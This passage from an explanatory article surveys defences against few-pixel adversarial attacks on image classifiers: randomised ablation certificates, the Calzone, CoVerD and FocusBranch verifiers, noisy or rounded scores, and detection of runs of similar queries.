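| 9 | 41.4% | 91.4% | yes |
| 10 | 44.8% | 94.8% | no |
| 12 | 51.1% | 101.1% | impossible |

No attack that changes nine pixels can alter this label, regardless of the colours used or how much the attacker knows about the network. With 45 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote can certify the label against changes to at most 11 pixels.

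Keeping more pixels improves accuracy but also makes it more likely that an altered pixel is among them. Levine and Feizi got the following results, where the last column is the largest budget against which at least half of all test images have a correct, certified label:

| | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
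| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The ImageNet figures come from 400 images. The median is low partly because the classifier gets 39% of them wrong. Among the images it gets right, the median is 33 pixels.

The method's certified accuracy falls quickly as the attacker changes more pixels. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that, against 25 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 13.28% when the method kept 25 pixels and zero when it kept 50, because a set of 50 kept pixels contains at least one altered pixel about 72% of the time.

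The defence lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and needs 10,000 forward passes for every prediction. On hardware that classifies 1,000 images a second, one prediction would take ten seconds.

Actual attacks may need to change more pixels than the certificate covers. In a test on 275 images, Pointwise changed a median of 31 pixels to fool the MNIST classifier or make it abstain. But Pointwise had made ABS look more robust than it was, so a better attack would probably need fewer pixels.

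Ablation certificates also hold only with a chosen level of confidence, because they rely on random samples. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier with deterministic certificates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN certified more images than randomised ablation at most pixel budgets.

### Calzone: proving a network safe as it is

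A verifier leaves the network unchanged and tries to prove, for one image at a time, that no change of up to $k$ pixels alters the label. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, far too many to check individually. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler Cohen presented in 2023, checks many sets together. If no recolouring of a set of 50 pixels changes the label, then no recolouring of any of its 2.1 million five-pixel subsets does either.

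The larger sets have to cover every possible choice of $k$ pixels. With four pixels A, B, C and D and a budget of two, the sets ABC, ABD and BCD cover all six pairs, so three checks replace six. Calzone works as follows:

1. Test random sets of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Choose the set size that should give the shortest total time.
3. Cover the image with sets of that size and try to prove each one safe.
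4. Break any set that fails into smaller sets that cover the same choices, and try again.
5. If a set of only $k$ pixels still fails, use an exact but slow solver, which either finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists.

The fast proofs in steps 3 and 4 calculate limits on the network's outputs, layer by layer. These limits are always valid but can be too loose, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. The exact solver settles the remaining cases.

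Calzone typically took a few minutes per image for perturbations of up to five pixels, and a few hours in the hardest cases. The exact solver alone was too slow at three pixels.

*Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) lists Calzone's results for single-pixel changes on the first 100 test images of each dataset. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, 61 of the 70 correctly classified images were safe from any one-pixel change. On five MNIST networks, the share was 95% to 99%. These results cover every possible colour, not just corner values. Some networks therefore withstand one-pixel attacks on most images, although these networks are small and most had adversarial training.

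### Faster verifiers and their limits

CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) as the successor to Calzone, mixes pixel sets of different sizes in one covering. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then tightened the individual proofs, which had let every pixel in a set change at once even though the attacker can change only $k$ of them.

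Suppose the margin is 1.0 and the five pixels in a set could lower it by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Together they could lower it by 1.2, so the older proof fails. But an attacker who can change only two of them can lower it by at most 0.8, so the label is safe. This change made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, using eight graphics cards and a limit of five hours per image.

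*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes another restriction of the earlier verifiers, which require all the changed pixels to lie inside one set. It can also prove statements such as "the label is safe whenever pixel A is among the changed pixels, wherever the others are". One such proof can cover a huge number of pixel combinations. The program estimates in advance which kind of proof will be faster for the image.

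Deng and colleagues tested it in November 2026 with four H100 graphics cards. Most networks had a limit of 30 minutes per image. The times below leave out the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, which they tested only at three pixels:

| Pixel budget | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by the improved CoVerD | FocusBranch, mean time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.6% | up to 17 seconds |
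| 4 | 98.8% | 92.1% | 0.5 to 135 seconds |
| 5 | 86.6% | 50.7% | 5 to 305 seconds |
| 6 | 56.8% | 20.3% | 54 to 602 seconds |

The percentages exclude images that the networks misclassified and images that already had a known attack. For example, one convolutional MNIST network with a budget of five classified 98 of 100 images correctly. Of these, 73 had no known attack, and FocusBranch proved 69 safe. The table lists this as a 94.5% success rate (69 of 73), but only 69% of the test images have a guarantee. The mean times also cover only successful proofs.

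There is much less evidence for CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues used ten images and a limit of three changed pixels. Five images qualified, and FocusBranch proved four of them safe in about five minutes each. All the networks were small, with at most 34,688 neurons, and none classified ImageNet images. This approach is still far from proving images safe against the 50-pixel attacks common on ImageNet. Randomised ablation can handle ImageNet, but it replaces the classifier with a slower and less accurate one.

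### Noisy, rounded and label-only answers

A service can also make its answers less useful to an attacker. This leaves the network as fragile as before, so it doesn't help against attackers with white-box access or a good surrogate.

Noise in the returned scores interferes with the comparisons a search relies on. Suppose the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the margin, and a proposed change would lower the true margin from 0.30 to 0.29. The difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of 0.028, so the change looks harmful 36% of the time and the attacker rejects it. A single reading that is too low can also stall the search. If the attacker records 0.25 when the true margin is 0.30, most later proposals that would lower it to 0.27 will appear to raise it.

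This noise should hinder few-pixel attacks less than attacks that estimate derivatives, because changing a whole pixel can have a large effect. A change that lowers the margin by 0.10 would appear to raise it only about once in 5,000 tries, whereas a finite-difference step that changes a probability by 0.0024 would be indistinguishable from the noise.

Random logit scaling, a defence from 2026, multiplies all the logits by a random factor. With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and ship, a factor of 0.5 gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 and a factor of 2 gives it 0.86. The label is "cat" either way, so accuracy doesn't change, but an attacker can't easily tell whether a pixel or the random factor changed the score.

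Adding noise to the input image can change the label as well as the scores, so it also disrupts label-only attacks, which work close to the boundary between classes. However, the noise can cause errors on ordinary images near that boundary.

Rounding the reported probabilities works best when the network is very confident. With two decimals, a probability of 0.9998 appears as 1.00, and the attacker sees no progress until it drops below 0.995. Once the probability is lower, the attacker can see the effect of a pixel that reduces it by several hundredths.

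Returning only the label hides the scores from attackers, but also from users who need to know how certain the answer is. It slows attacks but doesn't stop them, as the success of the label-only attack RLGPA shows. An exhaustive search over corner values also uses only labels, so rounding the scores or adding noise to them doesn't affect it.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker searching for adversarial pixels submits many versions of the same image. In a Sparse-RS attack with 50 pixels, any two queries differ in at most 100 of the 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet image, or 0.2%. A service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent image, compare new images with these fingerprints and block an account that sends too many near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) combines image similarity with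 the sequence of probabilities the classifier returns.

The detector has to react quickly. Sparse-RS with 150 pixels needed a median of 25 queries against one ImageNet network, so a service that waited for 50 similar images would miss more than half of those attacks. A lower threshold catches more of them but also flags people who upload bursts of photographs, frames from a video or several edits of one picture. The right threshold depends on how often a service's ordinary users do this.

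Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it, and adaptive attacks have weakened some defences based on noise, altered scores and query detection. Testing such a defence only against standard attacks can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.
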